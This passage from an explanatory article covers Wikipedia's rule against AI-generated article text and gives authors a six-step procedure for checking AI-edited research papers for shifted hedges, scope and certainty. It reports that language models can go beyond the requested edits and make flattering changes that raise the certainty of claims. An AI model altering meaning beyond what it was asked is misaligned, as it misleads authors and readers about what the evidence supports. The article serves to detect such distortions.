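Wikipedia has the most direct rule, a guideline that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite articles but lets editors use them to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing. More than 40 editors of the English edition discussed the guideline in March 2026 and overwhelmingly supported it, as Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The text quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) warns that models "can go beyond what you ask of them and change the meaning", so that the cited sources no longer support the text.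 That warning applies to a missing hedge as well as an invented fact. The test is whether the evidence supports the rewrite, not whether it says what the editor would like to have said, and this is the right standard for a research paper too.

All these rules leave the checking to the author. Writers in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues seldom edited the AI's text, and InkSync's users missed many errors that the program had flagged. Disclosure doesn't solve this problem, because readers who know that a model edited the paper still can't see which claims it changed.

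### A procedure for authors

No experiment has tested the following steps together, and the evidence for some of them is indirect.

1. **Write down the main claims before opening the model.** Note how certain each one is, whom it covers, whether it is causal and how precise the figure is. Nobody has tested whether this helps, but the rewrite can't influence a note that already exists.
2. **Ask for separate edits instead of a new draft.** Tell the model to preserve the certainty of each claim. That instruction reduced distortion in the tests by Belem and colleagues but left a great deal of it. Telling the model to reuse the original hedges and keep the scope is sensible but untested.
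3. **Compare every version with the original draft.** Small increases in certainty built up when models paraphrased the X-ray sentences repeatedly.
4. **Look up each hedge, causal verb and description of the sample in the new version.** InkSync's results suggest that people catch more errors when they know where to look, but the experiment didn't include this kind of error.
5. **Give both texts to a second model with a checklist of commitments.** Don't tell it which text is the original or who wrote it. Checklists made LLM judges much better at rejecting planted changes, though they may also lead judges to reject good paraphrases. Treat an objection as a reason to reread the sentence, and don't treat approval as proof.
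6. **Ask someone outside the project to compare the main claims.** A separate audit caught factual errors that InkSync's users had let through. Whether an outsider would also catch flattering changes that the author missed is untested.
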